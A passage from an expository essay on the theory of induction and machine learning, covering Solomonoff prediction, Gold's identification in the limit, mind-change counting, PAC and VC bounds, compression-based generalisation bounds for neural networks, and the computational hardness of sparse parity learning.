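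Putnam thought that scientists could escape the theorem by adopting the first hypothesis anyone has proposed that fits the data, and keeping it until it fails. This method settles on the true hypothesis if somebody eventually proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by the philosopher Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No computable process can supply all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. A Bayesian formula with access to the same supply would also do just as well. Human scientists therefore escape the theorem only if human invention is uncomputable, which nobody has shown.

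The theorem is a limited result because no single computable sequence defeats every learner. A predictor with that sequence built into it would get every digit right. A sequence as ordinary as 1, 0, 1, 0 can defeat a crude predictor. For a sophisticated one, the construction runs the predictor at every step and outputs the opposite of its prediction. Few natural processes would do that, but an opponent with a copy of the predictor's program could.

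### The Solomonoff predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher in artificial intelligence, proposed a predictor that learns every computable pattern but isn't computable. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object on the reference computer. A string of a million 1s and the first million digits of π both have very low complexity, because short programs print them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it has to store nearly all of it.

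Imagine that the reference computer reads its program from a series of coin tosses. Any particular program of length *L* bits then comes up with probability 2^−*L*. Solomonoff's probability for a string *x* is the chance that the computer's output begins with *x*:

*M*(*x*) = sum of 2^−length(*p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

(The sum counts a program only up to the last bit it needs to print *x*, so it doesn't count the same program repeatedly with different endings.) The *Solomonoff predictor* assigns probability *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*) to the next bit after *x* being a 1, where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1.

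Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 20 bits and one of 25. The shorter one has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer. If they disagree about the next digit, the predictor gives the shorter program's digit a probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent. If that digit is wrong, the predictor discards the shorter program and relies on the longer one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain that the same sum also covers random processes, such as flips of a biased coin, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce their probabilities.

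Solomonoff proved a limit on how much this predictor can get wrong. Let *μ* be the true environment, which can be any computable probability distribution over sequences, and let *K*(*μ*) be its Kolmogorov complexity. The error at each step is the difference between the predictor's probability of a 0 and the true probability. In the form given in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the theorem is:

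expected total of the squared errors, over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*(*μ*)

For an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence continues. An error of 0.5 or more has a square of at least 0.25, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 1,390. Rathmanner and Hutter's limit is twice as high because they add the errors for both digits. The theorem doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption, since each digit may depend on all earlier ones in any computable way.

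The limit is easiest to explain when chance plays no part. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, and the predictor always picks the digit it considers more probable. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong digit had at least as much weight as those that predicted the right one. The true program starts with a weight of 2^−1000 and keeps it. More than 1,000 mistakes would reduce the total weight below the weight of this one program, which is impossible, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes. This is the same halving that picked one hypothesis out of a billion with thirty answers, except that the hypotheses now start with unequal weights.

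When the environment is random, the proof keeps a running total of evidence instead of counting mistakes. Whenever the predictor's probabilities differ from the true ones, the evidence for the true environment over the mixture of all programs grows on average. The mixture includes the true environment with a weight of about 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), so the total can't exceed about *K*(*μ*) bits.

### What the guarantee costs

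Calculating *M*(*x*) exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print *x*. Running more programs for longer raises an estimate of *M*(*x*) toward the true value, but never shows how large the remaining error is. Researchers have built computable substitutes. One limits how long each program may run. Another, context tree weighting, averages efficiently over a large family of predictors that use only the last few digits. But for any computable predictor, including these, Putnam's recipe produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

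The guarantee also depends on the choice of reference computer. Any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the computer alters each complexity by at most the length of an interpreter. This result, the invariance theorem, means that the difference per digit shrinks as a sequence grows, but it doesn't limit the interpreter's length. An engineer could design a universal computer that prints one chosen billion-bit file from a one-bit program and needs a billion-bit program to print an endless run of 1s. An environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits on one computer could have a complexity of a billion bits on another, and the limit on the total squared error would rise from 347 to about 347 million.

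Agents that choose actions can suffer even more from a bad reference computer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any way of acting can count as optimal on some reference computer.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal computer. People could still write programs in any language by supplying an interpreter, but they would have to count the interpreter as part of what the learner already knows. This would make results comparable and stop anyone from hiding knowledge in the choice of computer. It wouldn't give any reason to expect the world's regularities to have short programs on that computer, since a computer with "grue" among its basic instructions would be just as universal as one with "green".

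### A defence in the style of Reichenbach

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data, and it is hard to know whether nature is like that. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers a defence that avoids this assumption. It resembles Reichenbach's argument that his rule would find a long-run frequency if any method could. The defence places no restriction on nature and assumes only that prediction methods are computable, as seems true of any procedure that a person or machine could follow step by step. The programs are then rival forecasters, and the question is whether a mixture of them predicts as well as the best one.

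A forecaster's logarithmic loss is one bit when it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, three for 1/8 and so on. On any sequence, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any forecaster in it by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, where *w* is the forecaster's starting weight. A forecaster that starts with a thousandth of the weight can therefore never get more than about ten bits ahead of the mixture. This guarantee covers every computable forecaster at once, while the similar guarantee for meta-induction covers only a finite group.

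The defence began by restricting the possible methods to computable ones, but the mixture of all computable forecasters isn't computable.

Around 1970, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found what looks like a solution. He widened the class to include probabilities that a computer can approach from below, with estimates that never fall. The wider class allows programs that stall, so they don't have to be weeded out, and a computer can list every member. A mixture of all the members is then itself a member. Solomonoff's *M* is such a mixture, so it seems to be a possible method that does as well as every other possible method.

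Sterkenburg shows that the solution fails for prediction, which requires the ratio *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*). The estimates of both numbers rise as the computation runs, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall, and a computer can't approach the true ratio from below.

To prove this, suppose that a computer could. Begin a sequence with 1s. An endless run of 1s is computable, so the predictor must at some point give another 1 a probability above one half, and the rising estimates would reveal such a point. Write a 0 there, then write 1s until the same thing happens, write another 0, and so on. The result might begin 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give every 0 in it a probability below one half. But the Solomonoff predictor learns every computable sequence, so the supposition must be false.

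One could widen the class again to include every prediction that a computer can approach with estimates that move both up and down. Putnam's original construction then works within the wider class, and Sterkenburg shows that it also works at every further level. In practice, a forecaster has to stop estimating at some point and announce a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it, but without such a rule nobody can carry out the procedure.

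Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the predictor is uncomputable but regard it as a gold standard, like perfect play in chess, which no computer can work out in full but practical programs approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff predictor on some reference computer, so the advice to approximate it rules none of them out. The chess analogy seems weak because a sequence's Solomonoff probability depends on the reference computer, whereas a chess position has one correct value.

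Despite these objections, the limit on the mixture's loss holds for any list of forecasters, including lists that a computer can handle. It caps how much a learner can lose by giving the best forecaster a low starting weight.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 the computer scientist Mark Gold studied learners that name a hypothesis instead of giving probabilities for the next observation. His standard of success, *identification in the limit*, requires the learner to settle on the right hypothesis after changing its hypothesis finitely many times, though it need not know that it has done so.

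Gold wanted to know how someone could learn a language from positive examples alone. The learner hears only sentences that belong to the language, in any order and with any repetitions, and eventually hears every one of them. Languages can be represented as sets of whole numbers.

Suppose the learner knows that the hidden set is finite. It can then guess that the set contains exactly the numbers it has seen so far. If the set is {2, 5, 9}, the guess becomes correct once all three numbers have appeared, and it never changes after that. The class of all finite sets is therefore learnable from positive examples, although it contains infinitely many sets.

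If we add the set of *all* whole numbers from 1 upward to the class, no learner can succeed on every set in it. Suppose one could, and we show it the number 1 over and over. These examples are a fair presentation of the set {1}, so the learner must eventually guess {1}. When it does, we show it 2 over and over until it guesses {1, 2}, as it must, then move on to 3, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the examples are a fair presentation of the set of all whole numbers. But the learner changes its mind infinitely many times, so it never settles on that set.

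This proof doesn't depend on the learner being computable, so even an uncomputable learner would fail. It fails because it sees only numbers that belong to the set. Every finite batch of such examples fits both some finite set and the set of all numbers, and no further example can rule out the larger set. If a teacher also lists the numbers that don't belong, the learner can succeed by guessing "all numbers" until the first excluded number appears, and from then on guessing the set of numbers it knows to belong.

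Gold's argument applies to any class of languages that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Most of the standard families of formal grammars define such a class. Linguists have long argued over what this implies about children, who learn to speak with few explicit corrections. The theorem assumes that the learner must succeed on every order of presentation, including one designed to mislead. A learner that knows something about how often examples appear could treat the long absence of a number as evidence that it doesn't belong.

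### Being right without a signal

A learner that has guessed the set {2, 5, 9} for a million examples may well be right, but it can't rule out that the next example will be 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) uses a phrase from William James to describe this, saying that "no bell tolls" when an inquiry reaches the truth.

Some hypotheses can be proved by a single observation. One white raven proves that not all ravens are black, and the inquiry can stop. If all ravens are black, no number of black ravens proves it, so an ornithologist who adopts that view after seeing the first raven is right from then on but can never be certain of it.

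A learner can sometimes settle on the right one of two answers even when neither can ever be proved or refuted. Suppose that either all swans are white or all are black, with finitely many exceptions, and that an observer sees an endless series of them. A hundred black swans would be consistent with either hypothesis. The encyclopedia's solution is to keep the current answer until more than 70 percent of the swans so far have the other color. The exceptions eventually run out and the true color comes to dominate, so the observer stops switching, but can't know at the time that a switch is the last one.

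### Counting changes of mind

As with Reichenbach's rule, a guarantee of eventually reaching the truth leaves far too many rules to choose from. So learning theorists also ask how many times a rule may have to change its hypothesis before it reaches the truth. Counting these changes gives an answer to Goodman's riddle about emeralds.

Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some point in the order of observation and blue from then on. The change could come at any emerald, so there are infinitely many versions of "grue". One rule guesses "all green" until a blue emerald appears, and then guesses the version of grue that fits. Another rule starts by guessing that emeralds turn blue at the third. If the third is green, it switches to "all green" and then behaves like the first rule. The table shows how many times each rule changes its guess.

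| What the emeralds do | Start with "all green" | Start with "blue from the third" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay green forever | 0 | 1 |
| Turn blue at the third | 1 | 0 |
| Turn blue at the tenth | 1 | 2 |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 |

A rule that starts with "all green" never needs more than one change, but any rule that predicts a switch to blue while all the emeralds so far are green will in some cases need at least two. To reach the truth if the emeralds stay green forever, such a rule must eventually change to "all green". If a blue emerald then appears, the rule must change again.

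This argument doesn't depend on vocabulary. Speakers of Goodman's grue language would word the guesses differently but count the same number of changes. The asymmetry arises because, given the two kinds of possibility, the first blue emerald would prove that some version of grue is true, while no observation can ever prove "all green". A rule designed to keep changes few therefore has to hold "all green" until a blue emerald appears.

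The rule that needs the fewest changes in the worst case depends on which sequences are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* explicitly assumes that emeralds never go from green to blue and back to green. With different background knowledge, the same reasoning can favour grue. Suppose a learner knows that the first two emeralds are green, and that the rest are blue until some point, if there is one, after which they are green forever. That point may come at the third emerald, in which case all emeralds are green. After two green emeralds, the rule with the fewest changes in the worst case predicts that the third will be blue. A long run of blue emeralds can force a rule that predicts green to switch to "blue from the third onward", and a green emerald after that forces it to switch again.

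Mind-change counting replaces a bias about words with a bias about what can happen. This is progress because people can argue about what can happen on scientific grounds, but those grounds rest on earlier inductions.

The result also depends on counting every change of mind. Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly prefer to count only changes from a true hypothesis to a false one, which are arguably the ones that matter. By this measure, starting with green has no advantage. If the emeralds stay green, a rule that keeps predicting blue for the next emerald replaces one false hypothesis with another, and its count stays at zero as long as it never abandons "all green" after adopting it.

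Oliver Schulte, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, also applied the method to conservation laws in particle physics, which explain why certain reactions between particles never occur. The rule with the fewest changes of mind adopts the laws that forbid as many unobserved reactions as possible while allowing all the observed ones. It requires at most *n* changes of mind for *n* known particles, and on the existing data its laws make the same predictions as the laws physicists had adopted.

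### No deadline

These theorems give little information about how quickly a learner succeeds. The best rule for emeralds changes its hypothesis at most once, but the change may come at the third emerald or at the trillionth. Identification in the limit guarantees only that there is a last change, with no bound on when it happens.

Solomonoff's theorem caps the predictor's total error but doesn't limit how late the errors can come. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls the predictor's convergence rapid in the sense that large errors are unlikely to be numerous. Suppose a source prints a trillion 0s and then begins a complicated pattern with a 1,000-bit program. Specifying when the switch happens takes about 40 bits plus a small overhead, so the cap rises only slightly above 347. The predictor would look almost perfect for the first trillion digits and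 make nearly all its errors afterwards.

Errors can also come almost entirely at the start. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a source that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The limit on total error is therefore large, but a learner has almost nothing left to learn after seeing the image once. They give a separate limit on future errors, which depends mainly on the complexity of the true environment *given* the data so far. This second limit is small if the past data contain most of what is needed to predict the future. A learner can't calculate it without knowing the true environment.

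The Solomonoff predictor's errors don't shrink steadily, even on a very simple sequence. After *n* 1s in a row, the probability it assigns to a 0 next is roughly 2^−*K*(*n*), where *K*(*n*) is the complexity of *n*. Round numbers have short descriptions, so the predictor assigns a higher probability to a break in the pattern after 1,000,000 digits than after 982,093, though the probability is very low in both cases.

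These theorems don't set a minimum learning time either. Under them, a learner whose bias suits its environment may predict well from the first few observations, and another may need a trillion. They also measure progress in observations, although the Solomonoff predictor uses unlimited computation between observations. A theorem that guarantees a stated accuracy after a stated number of examples must rest on more than the assumption that the environment is computable, usually a restricted hypothesis class and i.i.d. examples.

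## Theorems about how many examples a learner needs

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the standard now called PAC learning, which requires the learner's rule to be *probably approximately correct* after a stated number of examples. "Approximately correct" means that the rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. "Probably" means that the learner finds such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

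*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains why the standard needs both allowances. A random sample could contain the same example repeated many times, which would give the learner almost no information, so success can never be certain. Even a typical sample is finite and will miss some rare kinds of case, so a successful learner will still make some mistakes.

The guarantee holds for every distribution of cases, even if the learner knows nothing about it. But it assumes that the examples and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The simplest version also assumes that some rule in the hypothesis class is right about every case.

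### Counting the rules in a finite class

Suppose the class *H* contains |*H*| rules and the learner picks any rule that fits all *m* examples. It fails only if it picks a bad rule, meaning one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* examples with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that even one of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*). This is no more than δ if the number of examples is at least

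*m* = (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

Suppose ε = δ = 0.01, so that the learner has a 99 percent chance of finding a rule that is right at least 99 percent of the time. The class *H* contains all programs of up to 1,000 bits that answer yes or no to any input. There are fewer than 2^1001 such programs, so ln|*H*| is at most about 694, and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. The learner therefore needs at most about 70,000 examples, however many possible inputs there are. Cutting the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 900 examples.

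Accuracy costs much more. Thirty yes-or-no answers were enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion in the opening section, but for a billion rules this formula gives about 2,500 examples. Each of the thirty answers eliminated half of the hypotheses. A random example is a much weaker test of a rule that errs on 1 percent of cases, since such a rule has an even chance of surviving 69 examples in a row. That is why each extra bit of program length adds about 69 examples to the bound. (A learner that chooses its own questions can sometimes eliminate rules much faster.)

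Now let the class be all Boolean functions on strings of 20 bits, meaning every way of assigning yes or no to each string. There are 2^20 strings, about a million, and so 2^1,048,576 functions. The formula gives about 73 million examples, roughly 70 times the number of strings. A learner that had seen every string once would have nothing left to predict, so the bound gives no assurance of generalisation. The bound is also loose here. If all strings are equally likely, a learner that memorises the labels it sees and guesses the rest reaches 1 percent error after about 4 million examples. But the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can improve on memorising for every function.

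The difference between 73 million and 70,000 examples comes entirely from assuming that the true function has a program of at most 1,000 bits. Under that assumption, 70,000 examples are enough for a learner that considers only programs up to that length. The guarantee no longer applies if the assumption is false.

### When no rule in the class is right

Learning theorists call a guarantee *agnostic* if it doesn't assume that the class contains a perfect rule. The learner only has to come within ε of the best rule in the class, and the number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For the 1,000-bit programs, the square-root expression given earlier for empirical risk minimisation implies that about 3.5 million examples are enough to come within one percentage point of the best program on average.

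If the class contains a perfect rule, the learner can eliminate any rule that makes a single mistake. If the best rule errs on 20 percent of cases, the learner can distinguish it from rules that err on 21 percent only by counting mistakes, much like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 percent of the time.

A class may contain no perfect rule because the labels are noisy or because the class is too narrow. A detailed medical scan may settle whether a patient has an abnormality, for example, even though no rule in the learner's class classifies every scan correctly. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) ask whether learning takes fewer examples when each case has a fixed label. The answer depends on whether there is a limit, *K*, on the number of cases on which two rules in the class can disagree. If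 there is no limit, learning can still take on the order of 1/ε² examples. If there is, the number of examples grows only with 1/ε, and the new proof reduces its dependence on *K* from linear to roughly the cube root. The learner in the proof combines empirical risk minimisation with memorising the labels it has seen, which helps because a memorised label is never wrong when there is no noise.

### VC dimension and a limit on cleverness

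Counting the rules in a class doesn't work when the class is infinite, but some infinite classes are very easy to learn. One such class contains the rules of the form "the bread burns if the oven is hotter than *t* degrees". There are infinitely many possible values of *t*, yet a learner can estimate the threshold well from a few dozen loaves.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure of a class's size. A class *shatters* a set of cases if it contains a rule for every way of labelling them. Its *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set it shatters. The oven rules can label any single temperature either way, but they can't label a lower temperature "burns" and a higher one "doesn't burn", so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have 4.

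The VC dimension can be far larger than the number of adjustable numbers in a rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the sine curves sin(α*x*), which have a single adjustable number, α, and an infinite VC dimension. For any labelling of suitably placed points, some curve oscillates fast enough to fit it.

A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved how many examples a learner can't do without. For a class of VC dimension *v*, with ε at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100, every learner needs at least

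(*v* − 1)/(32ε)

examples for some distribution and some rule in the class.

The proof constructs a distribution in which most of the cases the learner needs are rare. For a class with VC dimension 101 and an ε of 0.01, it picks 101 cases that the class shatters. One case has a probability of 92 percent, and the other hundred share the remaining 8 percent equally. The formula gives 312 examples. A sample of that size contains about 25 draws from the hundred rare cases, so more than 70 of them probably never appear. Because the class contains every labelling of these cases, the labels the learner has seen don't help it predict the missing ones. It will guess wrong on about half of the missing cases on average, for an error of about 3 percent, which exceeds the permitted 1 percent.

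Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the data contain no information about the missing labels. A cleverer learner could do better only if it had a reason to expect some labellings more than others, which amounts to a stronger inductive bias.

For all Boolean functions of 20 inputs, the lower bound is about 3.3 million examples. For the 1,000-bit programs, the lower bound depends on how many labels a program can store. If a program can hold a table of 900 labels and a short instruction for looking them up, the lower bound is about 2,800, so the worst-case requirement is between 2,800 and 70,000 examples.

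For decades, the best general upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed differed by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the gap for classes that contain a perfect rule. The number needed is (*v* + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor. Doubling the VC dimension *v* or halving the permitted error ε at most about doubles this number.

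### Smooth functions and the curse of dimension

Many predictions are quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the learner may assume only that the quantity changes smoothly with its inputs. Statisticians measure how hard this is by the *minimax rate*, the speed at which the best possible method reduces its error on the least favourable function. Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out this rate in 1982. With *n* noisy examples, *d* input variables and a function with *s* derivatives, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

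*n*^(−2*s*/(2*s* + *d*))

For *s* = 1, a simple method shows where the formula comes from. It divides the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length *h* and predicts the average of the examples in each cube. The function changes by an amount proportional to *h* across a cube, which contributes a squared error proportional to *h*². Each cube holds about *nh*^*d* examples, so the noise left after averaging contributes an error proportional to 1/(*nh*^*d*). Smaller cubes reduce the first error and increase the second. The best compromise makes the two equal, at *h* = *n*^(−1/(2 + *d*)), where both are proportional to *n*^(−2/(2 + *d*)). By Stone's theorem, no method improves on this rate for every such function.

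The table shows how much more data the learner needs when *s* = 1.

| Input variables | To halve the squared error | To cut it to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 100 | 2 million billion times | 10^51 times |

Statisticians call this the *curse of dimension*. In ten dimensions, halving the width of the cubes multiplies the number to fill by 1,024. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that if the number of variables grows at the same rate as the logarithm of *n*, the error given by the formula does not shrink to zero.

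Stronger assumptions reduce the number of examples needed. A function of ten variables with ten derivatives can be learned at the same rate as a function of one variable with one derivative. If the function is a sum of separate functions of each variable, the one-dimensional rate applies however many variables there are. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) covers two other cases: the function depends on only a few of its variables, or the inputs lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The rate then depends mainly on the number of relevant variables in the first case and the dimension of the surface in the second.

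The formula describes how the error shrinks when data are plentiful. *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021) reports that it can understate the error in smaller samples, where a method may do better by using less smoothness than the function has.

### Errors that move and worst cases that never come

The i.i.d. assumption can make a PAC guarantee too optimistic, because ε limits the error rate only on the distribution that supplied the examples. If a driving system learns from roads where it snows on 1 percent of days, a rule with 1 percent error could be wrong on every snowy day. In a snowy region, that rule would fail all winter without violating the theorem. An agent whose own actions take it into unfamiliar situations has the same problem.

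The bounds can also be far too pessimistic. CIFAR-10, a standard set of test images, consists of small colour photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers. If a learner could assume only one derivative's worth of smoothness, halving its squared error in 3,072 dimensions would take 2^1537 times as much data. Yet neural networks learn to sort these photographs into ten categories, such as birds and trucks, from 50,000 examples. The photographs must have much structure that the theorem doesn't assume.

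VC dimension doesn't explain this success either. In an experiment that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn discuss, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of the training images with random ones. Standard networks still learned nearly all of these labels, although nothing in them could help with new images. A network that can fit arbitrary labels for its whole training set has too much capacity for a VC bound to guarantee anything about its accuracy on new images. Yet the same networks did well on new images when they were trained on the true labels, even without the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions.

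This doesn't contradict the theorems. A high VC dimension means that the learner will fail on some distribution, and photographs of birds and trucks need not follow such a distribution. But this doesn't explain why the learner succeeds on those photographs.

### Why large networks generalise

Wilson argues that a theorem older than deep learning already provides the explanation. In the derivation for finite classes, every rule had an equal share of the permitted chance of failure, δ. One can instead give each rule *h* a share in proportion to its prior probability *P*(*h*), provided that the prior is fixed before the learner sees the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

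true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

The guarantee now depends on the prior probability of the chosen rule instead of the size of the class, so the class can be infinite and can include large networks without penalty. A convenient prior weights rules by their length in bits, as the Solomonoff predictor does, under a coding scheme chosen in advance. A trained network then has a good guarantee if it fits its training data and compresses into a small file.

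With 50,000 examples, 95 percent confidence and no training errors, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error of at most about 26 percent. At 100,000 bits the limit is 83 percent, which is hardly better than guessing among ten categories. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't compress much below 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information, and its limit exceeds 100 percent. So this bound, unlike the VC bound, distinguishes networks that learned something from those that only memorised. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a refined version of the bound to prove, with at least 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

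Wilson adds that, after training, larger networks can often be compressed into smaller files than smaller networks can. This helps explain *double descent*, in which the error on new cases falls as a model grows, rises as it becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. Past that point, many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly, and adding more parameters increases the share of those settings that represent simple functions. Why larger networks have this stronger bias toward simple functions remains an open question.

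Some experiments suggest that the bias comes largely from the structure of the network, although Sterkenburg and Grünwald attributed much of it to the training procedure. Wilson cites a 2022 experiment in which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues picked parameters at random until a network fit its training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a likely reason. Far more parameter settings produce a given simple function than a given complex one, so a random setting is far more likely to produce the simple one. The probability of hitting on the right function by chance then replaces the number of rules in the PAC argument.

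Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling this preference "Occam's razor" hides a gap in the explanation. VC theory links generalisation to the simplicity of a whole *class* of functions, whatever the world is like. The newer explanation relies on the simplicity of an individual function, which depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no comparable theorem linking that kind of simplicity to generalisation. The compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the data. They also cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of common networks suits images well but tabular data poorly.

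The inequality holds for any prior and doesn't assume that the world is simple, so a small file does certify that a network will generalise to new cases from the same distribution. But this certificate is available only after training. Nobody can use the inequality beforehand to calculate how many examples the network will need, because that depends on how compressible the successful solutions turn out to be. This is one reason researchers measure learning curves instead of deriving them.

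### Learners that have to be computable

The standard definition of PAC learning allows a learner to be any mathematical function from samples to rules, even one that no computer could evaluate. In 2020 Sushant Agarwal and colleagues showed that if the learner must be a program, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that a class of rules can be learned.

*On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) proves this for a class with a VC dimension of only 1. Each case is a program, and rule number *s* labels it yes if the program halts within *s* steps when given its own code as input. Every rule is easy to compute by running the program for *s* steps. Raising *s* can only change labels from no to yes, so for any two programs, at least one of the four possible labellings never occurs.

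A computable learner for this class could be used to find, for any large enough group of programs, a pattern of yes and no answers that no rule in the class produces. One could then write programs that calculate this pattern for their own group and halt or keep running as it specifies. After enough steps, some rule in the class does produce the pattern, which is a contradiction. Like Putnam's argument, the proof uses the learner's own program to construct a case where the learner fails.

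Sterkenburg also studied computable learners that choose a rule from the class and can calculate in advance how many examples they need. He found that such a learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and some algorithm can always find a rule in the class with the fewest mistakes on a given sample.

Caro (2021), in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a class is learnable. For any program, Caro constructs a class that is finite, and therefore learnable, if the program halts. If the program runs forever, the class contains every rule that answers yes in only finitely many cases. It then has infinite VC dimension, so it isn't learnable. A general test of learnability would therefore determine which programs halt, which no algorithm can do. Caro also shows that for any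 consistent formal system of the usual kind that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a learnable class that the system can't prove learnable.

These results concern infinite classes, so they matter less for any particular machine. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16 billion) functions, so its class is finite and therefore learnable. If one of those functions is right about every case, about 1.1 trillion examples are enough for 1 percent error with 99 percent confidence. But the learner still has to find a function that fits all the examples, and the proof gives no faster method than trying the functions one by one.

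## Theorems about how much computation a learner needs

Trying candidates one by one is sometimes the fastest method anyone knows. A problem has a *statistical-computational gap* when the data are enough to determine the answer but no known fast method can find it. "Fast" usually means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### A rule that fifty examples determine

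In the *sparse parity* problem, each example is a string of random bits with a label. Suppose the strings have 100 bits and only ten positions matter. The label is "odd" if an odd number of those ten bits are 1, and "even" otherwise. The learner has to find the ten positions.

There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so singling out one takes about 44 bits of evidence. A wrong choice predicts the label of a random example correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong choices. After 50 examples, the expected number of wrong choices remaining is about 0.015, so the right one is nearly always the only one left.

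When 10 bits of a 100-bit string matter, a computer that checks a billion candidates per second can feasibly go through them all, in about five hours. If the strings have 1,000 bits and 20 of them matter, the evidence needed only about triples, to 138 bits, but the number of candidates rises to about 3 × 10^41. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take about 10^16 years. Even with 100-bit strings, a thousand times more computation would only raise the number of relevant positions that such a search can handle from 10 to 13.

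When the labels are noise-free, a far better method is *Gaussian elimination*, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations. Each position is assigned an unknown, which is 1 if the position matters and 0 if it doesn't. The label shows whether the sum of the unknowns, over the positions where the string has a 1, is odd or even. Each example is therefore a linear equation in an arithmetic that only keeps track of odd and even. Gaussian elimination adds these equations together to cancel one unknown at a time. About 110 examples are almost always enough, and the calculation takes roughly a million steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

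Elimination doesn't use the fact that only ten positions matter, so it needs about twice as many examples as are required to determine the answer. With 50 examples it would leave at least 2^50 solutions, and the learner would need either to search them for the one with exactly ten 1s or to get sixty more examples.

### What noise does to the fast method

If a random 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the amount of data the learner needs hardly changes. Each label still carries about half a bit of evidence, and with 160 examples there is a more than 99 percent chance that the right ten positions will disagree with fewer labels than any other ten. As the labels get closer to coin tosses, the evidence in each one shrinks with the square of its bias, according to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026). If 49 percent of the labels are wrong, the learner needs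 at least 150,000 examples to get 44 bits.

Elimination fails much sooner, because adding equations also adds their errors. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the sum of 50 equations is correct only 50.0007 percent of the time.

The learner could instead run elimination on random batches of about 100 examples, one after another, until it draws a batch without errors. About one in 38,000 such batches has no errors, so a computer can solve the 100-bit problem this way. With 1,000 bits, the batches must be ten times larger, and only about one in 6 × 10^45 has no errors.

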